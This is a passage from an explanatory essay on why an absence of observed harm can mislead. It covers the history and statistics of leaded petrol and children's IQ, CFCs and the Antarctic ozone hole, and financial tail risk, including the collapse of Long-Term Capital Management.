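The doctors also looked for symptoms and for the speckled red blood cells that lead can cause. One of them took each man's work history and gave him a random number, so the other examiners did not know who had used leaded petrol. The committee included the factory workers to check that its methods could detect lead poisoning, and the doctors found definite symptoms among them but none among the drivers and garage workers. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use.

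If leaded petrol had poisoned garage workers the way lead dust poisoned factory workers, these doctors would very probably have seen it. They found no definite case among the 134 men who used leaded petrol, which by the rule of three puts the rate of recognisable poisoning below about 1 in 45. But the men had typically used it for only about two years, and the doctors examined them at a single point in time rather than following them. They examined no women or children, so they could not have detected slow harm to a child.

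The committee recognised most of these limits. It warned that it had studied few people for a short time, and that longer experience might reveal "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said the investigation must continue and urged Congress to fund further work. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, reports that the Public Health Service instead left the industry to carry out and pay for further studies. The press widely treated the committee's verdict as a finding that leaded petrol was safe, and sales resumed in June 1926. By the early 1970s American cars were using more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

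### Kehoe's rule of proof

The advice to let the industry pay came from Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate its poisoned workers. At the conference he promised that distribution of leaded petrol would stop immediately if anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public. He argued that until then nobody should give up so useful a material "on the basis of opinions". Whoever alleged harm had to prove it, and sales would continue in the meantime.

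Over the next forty years Kehoe supported this rule with a theory of how the body handles lead. He found lead in everyone he tested, including people who did not work with it, and concluded that it was a natural part of the human body. He argued from experiments on volunteers that people in most circumstances come to excrete as much lead as they take in. He also held that lead has a *safe dose*, a level of exposure below which it does no harm. He put the safe level in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, and said that poisoning in young children did not begin below about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

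Each part of the theory made harm harder to prove. If lead is natural, finding it in a child's blood is no cause for concern. If harm begins only at a threshold, and doctors recognise it only by symptoms such as colic or convulsions, a child without symptoms counts as unharmed. By Kehoe's standards, a child who had lost five IQ points to lead did not have lead poisoning.

Kehoe's rule is sometimes summarised, as in LITFL's *Precautionary Principle and the Kehoe Principle*, as the claim that no evidence of risk is evidence of no risk. This is a little unfair to his 1925 position, which was about who had the burden of proof while the facts were uncertain. Such a rule can be reasonable if harm would appear quickly and sales would then stop. Neither condition held for harm from exhaust fumes, and by 1966 Kehoe was making the stronger claim. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked him at a hearing whether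 doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning, he replied that few people would be as certain of it as he was.

The people who had to prove harm also lacked the means to look for it. The industry built Kehoe's laboratory, financed most of his research, and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Kehoe described his laboratory as the only source of new information on safe limits for lead. Needleman, a leading opponent of the industry, says that for about fifty years nearly all the money for lead research came from industry, and most of it went to Kehoe. Kehoe agreed on this point, telling the Senate that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the makers and distributors of lead additives.

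### When everyone is exposed

To find out whether lead does harm, researchers have to compare people who have absorbed it with people who have absorbed none, or much less. Kehoe's comparison groups kept turning out to have absorbed lead too. Even the untreated animals in his early experiments absorbed it, because dust from returned cans of tetraethyl lead had drifted into their room. His first human comparison group was men at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive but breathed the plant's air. After critics objected, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers too. His own measurements showed that the pottery they cooked in and ate from contained lead.

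Kehoe treated the amount of lead in these people as the normal human level. But if everyone is exposed, the average shows only what is common, and comparing people with it cannot reveal harm they all share. IQ tests have the same weakness. Their publishers set the average score at 100 for whatever population they test, so if lead lowered every child's ability by five points, the average would still be 100.

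Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the problem while measuring the age of the Earth. He kept finding far more lead in his chemicals, and in soil and ice, than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water so that he could measure samples without adding lead to them. In a 1965 paper, he used geochemical evidence to estimate how much lead people would carry if nobody had ever mined it. He concluded that Americans carried about 100 times that amount, and that city air contained about 2,000 times the natural concentration. Patterson wrote that the levels Kehoe called normal were merely typical. His work on dated layers of Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and mummies from before the Iron Age provided the uncontaminated comparison that Kehoe lacked.

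Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. He accepted that people had changed the chemistry of their own bodies, but thought that the body had coped. Patterson's estimate showed that people's lead levels were unnatural, but not whether they were harmful. It did rule out the argument that humans must be used to this much lead because they had always lived with it.

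*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a later estimate that people in pre-industrial times had 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). A survey between 1976 and 1980 found that 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 µg/dL. Researchers therefore could not have found an unexposed group of American children, and could only compare children who had absorbed a lot of lead with children who had absorbed less.

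### Teeth, and the argument over confounding

Lead soon leaves the blood, but teeth store it, so Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured it in children's milk teeth. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead levels* (1979) compared 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group did significantly worse on an intelligence test and on tests of attention and understanding speech. The Environmental Defense Fund puts the difference in IQ at about four points.

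The obvious objection was *confounding*, in which something that accompanies the exposure causes the difference. Children in poor neighbourhoods with old housing absorb more lead, and poverty can lower test scores by itself. Needleman's group checked 39 other variables and found that none explained the gap. Sceptics were not satisfied, and as late as 2005, *Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children* (Koller, Levy and colleagues) cited a warning against attributing differences of only 3 to 10 IQ points to environmental exposure.

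The best answer came from Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*. They pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia, which had followed the children from birth or infancy. Before any adjustment, IQ fell by 4.66 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of blood lead. After adjustment for the mother's IQ and education, the home environment, birth weight and study site, the figure was 2.70. So confounding was real, and accounted for about two-fifths of the raw association. But adding six more variables changed the result by less than 5%, and leaving out any one of the seven studies changed it by less than 13%. The adjusted relationship is:

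IQ points lost ≈ 2.70 × ln(higher blood lead ÷ lower blood lead)

A rise from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL therefore lowers IQ by about 3.9 points, a rise from 10 to 20 by another 1.9, and a rise from 20 to 30 by another 1.1. The first few micrograms do the most damage, the opposite of what we would expect if Kehoe were right about a safe dose. But a logarithmic curve assumes there is no safe dose, so the formula alone does not refute him. Better evidence comes from the 103 children whose measured blood lead never reached 7.5 µg/dL. Among them, IQ still fell as lead rose, and more steeply than in the other children, though the exact slope is uncertain with so few children.

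Ernhart, one of the original collaborators, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006) that the team had used the blood test closest in time to the IQ test because it gave the strongest association, which might reflect poorly controlled social factors. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that the collaborators, including Ernhart, had agreed in advance to use whichever measure was strongest. That rule still favours a high estimate, but the choice made only a moderate difference. The estimated loss between children near the bottom and top of the exposure range was 7.1 IQ points with the chosen measure and 4.4 to 6.2 with the other three.

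Some unmeasured confounding may remain, since the team had no data on mothers' depression, for instance. But it is hard to see how this could explain the whole effect in seven such different places. Experiments on rodents and monkeys, where social class plays no part, also show that lead impairs learning. *Quantifying uncertainty* (Sell, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) notes criticisms of the 2005 analysis, including a conversion error in one group's blood lead. It pools twelve studies from 2005 onwards and gets nearly the same estimate, 2.45 points per log unit, or 2.28 with a different statistical method. However, the studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find no loss.

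### A few points each

A child whose IQ is 97 instead of 100 because of lead looks like any other child. Scores can change by that much from one test to the next, and nobody can know what the child would have scored without lead. Researchers often call such effects "clinically insignificant", as Holtcamp (2012) points out in *Brain Tax*, but that term describes the effect on an individual child, not the total effect across all children.

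McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. They used blood surveys from 1976 onwards, worked out earlier blood lead levels from sales of leaded petrol, and converted the results to IQ with the 2005 findings. The estimated loss was greatest among the 20.8 million people born between 1966 and 1970, at an average of 5.9 points each.

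A loss of that size has the largest effects at the two ends of the IQ range. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so without the loss about 470,000 of those 20.8 million people would score below 70, the usual boundary for intellectual disability. If everyone lost 5.9 points, about 1.1 million would. The number above 130 would fall from about 470,000 to 170,000. A doctor who examined any of the extra 650,000 people below 70 could not have told that lead was responsible.

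Researchers can detect a loss like this only in groups, and how many children they need depends on how much lead the comparison group has in its blood. Suppose they test children with 20 µg/dL and want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the comparison children have 2.4 µg/dL, the expected gap is 5.7 points, and about 110 children per group are enough. If the comparison children have 15 µg/dL, the expected gap is only 0.8 points, and the researchers need more than 5,000 per group. A large harm can therefore be practically undetectable when the comparison children have also been exposed to lead. To detect a gap of four points, like the one in the 1979 study, researchers need about 220 children per group. Needleman's groups were much smaller, so he could easily have found no significant difference.

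The figure of 824 million covers all childhood exposure to lead, including lead from paint and pipes, though McFarland and his co-authors consider petrol the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. It also depends on the 2005 analysis, which is itself uncertain. Using the slopes that Sell and colleagues found would lower it to roughly 700 or 750 million. The same American team has since applied its method to mental illness, and Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports higher rates of depression and anxiety than there would have been without leaded petrol. Reuben compares the effect on most people to "a low-grade fever", too mild to send them to hospital.

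### Taking the lead out

The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972, when few published studies supported one. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, the agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without "irrefutable evidence of harm", which reversed Kehoe's rule.

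The amount of lead in children's blood fell as lead in petrol declined. About 99% of Americans born between 1976 and 1980 had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood as small children, compared with 1.4% of those born between 2011 and 2015. Shanghai began to withdraw leaded petrol in 1997, and *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of its children above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8% to 25.7% within a year. Other sources of lead may have declined at the same time. Still, such rapid falls are hard to reconcile with Kehoe's view that the lead in ordinary people was mostly natural. Road use of leaded petrol ended worldwide in July 2021, when Algeria stopped producing it, according to ZME Science (2022).

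Before 1970, American doctors considered a child's exposure excessive only when blood lead reached 60 µg/dL. Officials lowered that figure in steps to 10 by 1991, and the current reference value is 3.5. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* explains that this value marks the most exposed 2.5% of young American children. It identifies children with unusually high levels, but children below it may still be harmed.

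### What a regulator could have asked for in 1925

M. DeM. Touart, a doctor at the 1925 conference, proposed the opposite of Kehoe's rule, that leaded petrol should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. This would have spared a great many children, but it is not a workable general rule, because nobody can conclusively prove that a product is harmless. A regulator who required such proof would have had to keep out many good products too.

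A regulator in 1925 also could not have known about the IQ loss. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at fairly low exposures to 1979. But people did know that lead is a poison that builds up in the body, that this compound had killed workers, and that exhaust fumes would reach everyone, including people who had never chosen to use leaded petrol. They also had reason to think that the compound was replaceable. Henderson told the conference that other substances could prevent knocking, and Kovarik finds that General Motors' own researchers did not believe lead was the only option. A regulator should need less evidence of harm to hold back a product that is easier to replace.

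A fair demand would have fallen between Kehoe's and Touart's. The makers could have been required to show that someone had looked for harm in a way likely to find it, with sales allowed only while the search continued. That would have meant re-examining the Ohio men every few years, measuring lead in children, and keeping leaded petrol out of a few cities for comparison. The industry could have paid for this work, as long as it did not choose the researchers or keep the data.

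Such a programme might still have missed the damage to intelligence for decades, since nobody had a particular reason to test for it and differences between cities could have confused the results. But it would probably have shown much sooner that lead was building up in the general population. The 1926 committee asked for further study but did not make sales depend on it, so sales went ahead even though the government declined to fund the research.

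## CFCs: harm where no safety test had looked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley, one of the General Motors chemists who had discovered that adding lead to petrol prevents engine knock, developed them as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators then used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, poisonous gases that sometimes leaked and killed people at home. In April 1930 Midgley inhaled one of the new gases in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

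Animal tests and forty years of use supported his claim. By the early 1970s factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs, for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. If the gas had poisoned people at ordinary levels, or caught fire, the victims would have been close to the leak and somebody would very probably have noticed. The record was strong evidence against poisoning and fire, but no evidence about what the gas did after it left the room, because no safety test had covered that and nobody measured CFCs in the open air until the 1970s.

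### Where the gas went

Most gases that people release do not stay in the air for long. Rain washes them out, sunlight splits them, or hydroxyl radicals (reactive fragments of water molecules) react with them, often removing a hydrogen atom. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, contain no hydrogen, and do not break up in the sunlight that reaches the ground. The stability that made them safe in a kitchen also kept them in the air long enough to reach the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 km above most of the world. The ozone there absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, but high in the stratosphere that light is still strong enough to break CFCs apart.

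James Lovelock, a British chemist, had invented a detector that could measure CFCs in air at a few parts per trillion. On a research ship's voyage from Britain to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972, he found CFC-11 all along the route, at about 50 parts per trillion. He and his colleagues thought it would be useful for tracing winds, and wrote in 1973 that its presence constituted "no conceivable hazard". They were right if they meant poisoning, since the usual workplace limit for CFC-11 is about 20 million times higher than the level they found. Lovelock later said that he should have written "toxic hazard".

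Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what would eventually happen to the gas. Lovelock's measurements implied that most of the CFC-11 ever made was still in the air. Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina went through the ways in which the atmosphere might remove it, and found only one that mattered, ultraviolet light in the stratosphere. In June 1974 they published the consequence in *Nature*:

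CFC + ultraviolet light → Cl + the rest of the molecule

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The last step frees the chlorine atom (Cl) to attack another ozone molecule (O₃), so one atom can destroy around 100,000 of them before something removes it. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. They used laboratory chemistry, Lovelock's measurements and production figures to predict ozone loss that nobody had yet observed.

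### Waiting for an observed loss

Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs threatened health. Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded petrol in 1925. In the few years after Du Pont's statement, the industry argued that ozone depletion should be observed before any further regulation. It pointed out, correctly, that nobody had detected any and that all the figures came from computer models.

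The figures also kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued at about the current rate:

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Chemists were still measuring the reaction rates, and each correction changed the predicted ozone loss. By 1984 it was reasonable to think the problem was smaller than Molina and Rowland had feared.

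Taking comfort from the lack of an observed loss was less reasonable. According to the models, CFCs had so far removed roughly 1% of the world's ozone, but natural levels vary by much more than that with the seasons and the weather. If the true loss in 1980 was 1%, and the best estimate of the trend had a standard error of 1%, a conventional statistical test would have had only about a 17% chance of detecting the loss. Someone who thought it 50% likely that Molina and Rowland were right should have lowered that only to about 46% after hearing that nobody had found a loss.

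Some governments acted early. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. But other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its earlier peak.

### Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since the 1950s. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and 100 units of ozone would form a layer 1 mm thick at ground level. The average at Halley Bay in October, the middle of the Antarctic spring, was around 300 units until the early 1970s. By October 1984 it had fallen by a third, to about 200.

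Joe Farman, who led the work, did not trust the first low ozone readings. According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, new instruments gave readings in 1984 as low as the year before's, and the team then went back through its records and found a spring loss that had been growing. Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the finding in *Nature* on 16 May 1985. They suspected chlorine from CFCs, but the reactions in the models of the time could not have destroyed nearly that much ozone.

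### The readings that NASA's software flagged

NASA's satellite software flagged any ozone reading below 180 Dobson units as doubtful, because nobody had ever recorded so little ozone. It kept those readings, contrary to a popular story that the satellite detected the ozone hole first but its software threw the low values away.

The NASA team noticed that the satellite's data for October 1983 contained far more flagged readings than usual. According to RealClimate (2017), a site run by climate scientists, the usual cause of such a jump is a faulty sensor, and the first check is to compare the satellite with instruments on the ground. The British data were not public, so the only Antarctic ozone data available for comparison came from the South Pole, where the reading was about 300 units. That figure, which later turned out to be wrong, made the satellite's readings look faulty.

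By July 1984 NASA scientists were studying the low ozone values, almost a year before the British paper came out. In August 1985 team member Pawan Bhartia presented a satellite map at a meeting in Prague, showing the full extent of the ozone hole for the first time. The story about deleted data began when a NASA colleague who was not working on ozone data at the time gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

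The flag therefore delayed the discovery but did not destroy the evidence. A cut-off based on past readings will always flag the first signs of an unprecedented harm, along with many more instrument faults. NASA's scientists were right to suspect the sensor, but they had only one ground station to check it against. During those months, anyone who took NASA's silence to mean that Antarctic ozone was normal would have been misled, because the team had the low readings and had not yet decided whether to believe them.

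### Why the loss came so suddenly

Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is normally in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). The models of the early 1980s covered reactions between gases, and as gases these two barely react with each other. But in the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent. When the air cools below about −78°C, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and the two compounds react quickly on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

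HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine (Cl₂) escapes as a gas. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which takes away the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise lock the chlorine up again. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine into single atoms, and the main cycle of destruction begins:

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

Each turn of the cycle converts two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen and returns both chlorine atoms. The slowest step is the second, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO) have to meet. If there is twice as much ClO, there are twice as many molecules and each meets others twice as often, so the step goes four times as fast:

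rate of ozone loss ∝ (amount of ClO)²

Suppose that at some early date this cycle destroyed 2% of the ozone over Halley Bay each spring, and that ClO then doubled twice:

| ClO, relative to the early date | Ozone lost each spring | Ozone left, from 300 Dobson units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 294 |
| 2 | 8% | 276 |
| 4 | 32% | 204 |

The October average at Halley Bay already varied by 10 or 20 units from year to year, so the first loss would have been invisible and the second would have looked like a run of poor years. The third is about what Farman found. A straight line through the first two rows gives a loss of 20% in the third, but an observer could not have drawn even that line, because natural variation hid the early losses. The real relationship is a little less steep, since bromine also helps destroy ozone and its contribution grows more nearly in proportion to ClO.

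Chlorine in the stratosphere had been rising steadily for decades when, around 1980, it passed a *tipping level*, a level of exposure, stock or capability above which harm appears abruptly. This level was not a safe dose, because smaller amounts of chlorine had already been destroying some ozone. The place, season and instrument were the same in the 1960s as in the 1980s, but the air held much less chlorine in the 1960s, so exchangeability failed and the earlier springs were a poor guide to the later ones.

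Bhartia (2018) counts the discovery of the ozone hole among the surprises that happen more often than theories of random events predict. It felt that way to the people involved, but the hole was bound to form with that much chlorine in the air and a cold enough winter, and it has formed every year since. The models did not predict it because they left out polar stratospheric clouds.

### The flights of 1987 and the treaty

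In 1986 there were three explanations of the ozone hole. That year, Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that chlorine released on cloud particles was destroying ozone. Others thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone.

NASA tested the three explanations by flying instruments into the hole from Punta Arenas in Chile in August and September 1987. Rising air would have carried up gases from lower down, but these were scarce, which meant that the air had been sinking. The solar theory required extra nitrogen oxides, but there were unusually few. ClO, however, was more than a hundred times its normal level inside the vortex. It was already high there in late August, when ozone had hardly fallen. By mid-September ozone had dropped steeply in the same places where ClO was high. Wang, Solomon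 and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, treat man-made chemicals as the hole's primary cause, and no serious rival explanation remains.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the flights were still under way. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its negotiators based it on the general theory of ozone loss rather than on the hole, because nobody had settled what caused the hole. After the flights produced their results, governments tightened the treaty, and in 1992 they agreed that industrial countries would stop making CFCs by 1996. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, said countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

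### Decades of delay

The atmosphere removes CFCs very slowly. If all emissions stopped, the share of a gas still in the air after t years would be:

share remaining = e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the gas's atmospheric lifetime, about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the other main CFC. Fifty years after the last emission, 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 would still be in the atmosphere. Real emissions also did not stop at once, because old refrigerators and foam keep leaking.

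The same arithmetic shows why the first version of the treaty, signed in 1987, was too weak. CFC-12 has a lifetime of 102 years, so about 1% of the amount in the air breaks down each year. In the mid-1980s, new emissions were adding about 5% a year. Emissions had to fall by about four-fifths just to stop the amount from growing, but the treaty required a cut of only half.

The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates from the UN's 2022 scientific assessment. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 outside the polar regions, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, about 70 years after industrial countries stopped making CFCs.

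The size of the ozone hole in a single year is little evidence of whether the recovery is on course. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

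The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that continuing leaks from these uses account for part of the delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

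Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used to replace CFCs, contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that their use was growing by 10 to 15% a year when governments extended the treaty to them in 2016. Unlike the damage from CFCs, the warming from HFCs was known to scientists in advance, and governments accepted it for a time to save the ozone layer.

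### Whether the evidence of the 1970s was enough

The people who wanted to wait had a serious case. Within eight years, estimates of the eventual ozone loss had more than doubled and then fallen by at least three-quarters, which made them a poor basis for closing an industry. Chemists had made a similar prediction in the early 1970s about exhaust from a fleet of supersonic airliners, and by the end of the decade revised reaction rates had cut the predicted loss to almost nothing. CFCs had also made refrigeration safer by replacing refrigerants that killed people.

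Molina and Rowland correctly predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, but they expected a gradual loss, mostly at around 40 km. The severe loss occurred at 12 to 20 km, over Antarctica in spring, through reactions they had not considered. In 1984, models still predicted much less damage than had already happened.

But the critics did not distinguish the size of the ozone loss, which was very uncertain, from the mechanism, which was much less so. Scientists could check each step of the mechanism without waiting for ozone to disappear. Lovelock had shown that the gas was building up, and laboratory work showed that ultraviolet light breaks it apart and that chlorine destroys ozone. Balloon flights in 1975 and 1976 found that CFC concentrations fell with height in the stratosphere, as they should if light was destroying the gas there, and then detected ClO. After that, doubters had to assume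 that some unknown process would cancel the damage, but an unknown process could equally make it worse, as reactions on polar stratospheric clouds did.

Waiting was also unusually harmful. A city that bans leaded petrol has cleaner air within weeks, but CFCs that escaped in 1975 will still be destroying ozone in 2050. The amount of CFCs in the atmosphere nearly doubled between Molina and Rowland's paper and Farman's. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. Two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065 in that simulation.

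None of this required a complete ban in 1974, when nobody had good substitutes for every use. Spray cans were the right place to start because they accounted for most American CFC emissions and manufacturers could switch to other propellants or simple pumps within a few years. Without CFCs, makers of household refrigerators might have had to return to sulphur dioxide.

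## Financial tail risk: steady gains that hide rare losses

Some financial positions earn a small profit almost every month, until one loss exceeds all the profits combined. The risk of such a rare, large loss is called *tail risk*. The loss comes without the kind of warning seen in Antarctic ozone, which fell a little each spring before it fell a lot.

Selling insurance has this pattern. So does selling a put option, a contract that lets the buyer sell a share at a fixed price before a set date. Suppose a share trades at 100, and a trader charges 1 for the right to sell it to him at 80 within the month. If the price stays above 80, the buyer doesn't use the right and the trader keeps the 1. If the price falls to 50, the trader has to pay 80 for a share worth 50, and loses 29 after the fee.

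This business is sound if the fees cover the expected losses and the seller keeps enough money to pay them. A fire insurer sees fires every week and can check its prices against its claims, but sellers of protection against rarer events may go for years without any claims.

### Sixty good months

Take a trader who gains 1 a month with probability 0.995 and otherwise loses 300:

expected result per month = 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 300 ≈ −0.5

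chance of 60 months without a loss = 0.995^60 ≈ 74%

The strategy loses money on average, but about 74% of the people who follow it have no losses after five years. An investor who thought it 50% likely that a trader was using this strategy, rather than one that never loses, should still think it 43% likely after five years without a loss.

A record without a loss also looks the same however large the rare loss is. If the loss were 100 instead of 300, the strategy would gain about 0.5 a month on average, and the chance of five years without a loss would still be 74%.

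To break even with a loss of 300, the trader needs the monthly chance of a loss to be below 1 in 301. By the rule of three, 60 months without a loss show only that this chance is probably below 1 in 20. Lowering that limit to 1 in 301 would take about 900 months without a loss, or 75 years.

### The peso problem

Economists encountered a version of this problem in Mexico. The government held the peso at 12.5 to the US dollar from 1954 until August 1976, but in the later years peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. Someone who studied only those years could have concluded that the extra interest carried no risk. Then the government let the peso float, and within weeks it lost more than a third of its value.

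A *peso problem* arises when people reasonably allow for a rare event, but their behaviour looks mistaken because the event does not occur in the period under study. Suppose peso deposits paid an extra 4% a year, and there was a 10% chance each year of a devaluation that would cost savers 40%. The extra interest would equal the average yearly loss from devaluation, but in every year without a devaluation it would look like profit with no risk. There would be a 59% chance of five such years in a row.

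The idea is easy to abuse, because anyone can explain away a real profit by imagining a disaster that has not happened yet. It is more convincing when someone can name the disaster and say what would cause it, as people easily could in Mexico, where the government had devalued the peso before.

### Why averages and volatility mislead

Investors usually measure risk by volatility, the standard deviation of past returns. The trader with 60 perfect months has a measured volatility of zero, which would place him among the safest traders in the market, but his true volatility is about 21 a month.

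Even when a record contains some losses, it can be a poor guide to larger ones. Suppose a share index falls by at least 5% in a day about once every two years. If daily returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, it should fall by at least 10% in a day about once in 900,000 years. But losses may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are much more common than the bell curve allows. In a power law, one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the size of a loss always divides its frequency by the same number, which is roughly eight for share prices. The index would then fall by at least 10% in a day about every 16 years, and by at least 20% about every 128 years. American shares fell by more than 20% on 19 October 1987. A few years without a large fall would fit both distributions about equally well.

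Heavy tails also make sample averages unreliable. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Nicholas Taleb points out that in some power-law distributions, 92% of observations lie below the true average. A few enormous values pull the average up, and most samples contain too few of them. An insurer who prices heavy-tailed risks by the average of past claims will therefore usually charge too little.

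Banks and funds widely use a measure called *value-at-risk*, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed in, say, 99% of days or months. It doesn't measure how large the losses could be in the remaining 1%. The trader in the example loses money in only 0.5% of months, so his monthly value-at-risk at the 99% level shows no loss. Analysts also estimate value-at-risk from past prices, and if those prices come from calm years, the estimate is reliable only if the calm continues.

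### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for rich people and institutions. John Meriwether, a former vice-chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994, and his partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* lists its returns as 20% in 1994, 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997. A dollar invested at the start had become about $2.83 by the end of 1997.

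Long-Term Capital Management looked for pairs of similar securities with slightly different prices, bought the cheaper one, sold the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. Each trade earned very little per dollar, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the profits worthwhile. According to the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the fund returned $2.7 billion to its investors at the end of 1997, which left it with $4.8 billion of capital, but apparently kept its positions as large as before. In August 1998 it held more than $125 billion of assets. A fall of less than 4% in their value would have wiped out the fund's capital, compared with 6% if it had kept the $2.7 billion.

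On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on some of its debt. Frightened investors sold risky securities and bought safe ones, and the price gaps widened in almost every market where LTCM had bet that they would narrow. The fund had spread its money across many countries and kinds of security, but it was making much the same bet in all of them. It lost $1.8 billion in August, 44% of its remaining capital. In September fourteen banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to prevent a collapse, in exchange for 90% of the fund.

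At the rescue price, the original owners' remaining 10% was worth about $400 million. Someone who invested a dollar in 1994 and withdrew nothing would have had about 24 cents. Investors who took money out at the end of 1997 did much better.

Before the crisis, LTCM maintained that its positions were about as risky as shares in large American companies bought without borrowed money. The President's Working Group found that LTCM's risk models, like those of other firms, relied on data from more stable periods. The models underestimated how large shocks could be and how likely different markets were to fall together. They also assumed that the fund could sell its positions quickly, although in some markets it was so large that its own sales would push prices down.

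Four good years could not have shown that the fund was safe. If a panic of this kind comes about once in ten years, there is a 66% chance that four years pass without one. The fund's record also reduced the scrutiny that normally makes a good record more convincing. The fund told its lenders and investors very little about its positions, and the inquiry concluded that they tolerated this partly because of its "impressive track record".

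Not all of the trades were bad. The fund sold most of its positions under the banks' control and had repaid the $3.6 billion by the end of 1999. But a borrower can go bankrupt before prices reach the level it correctly predicted.

### AIG

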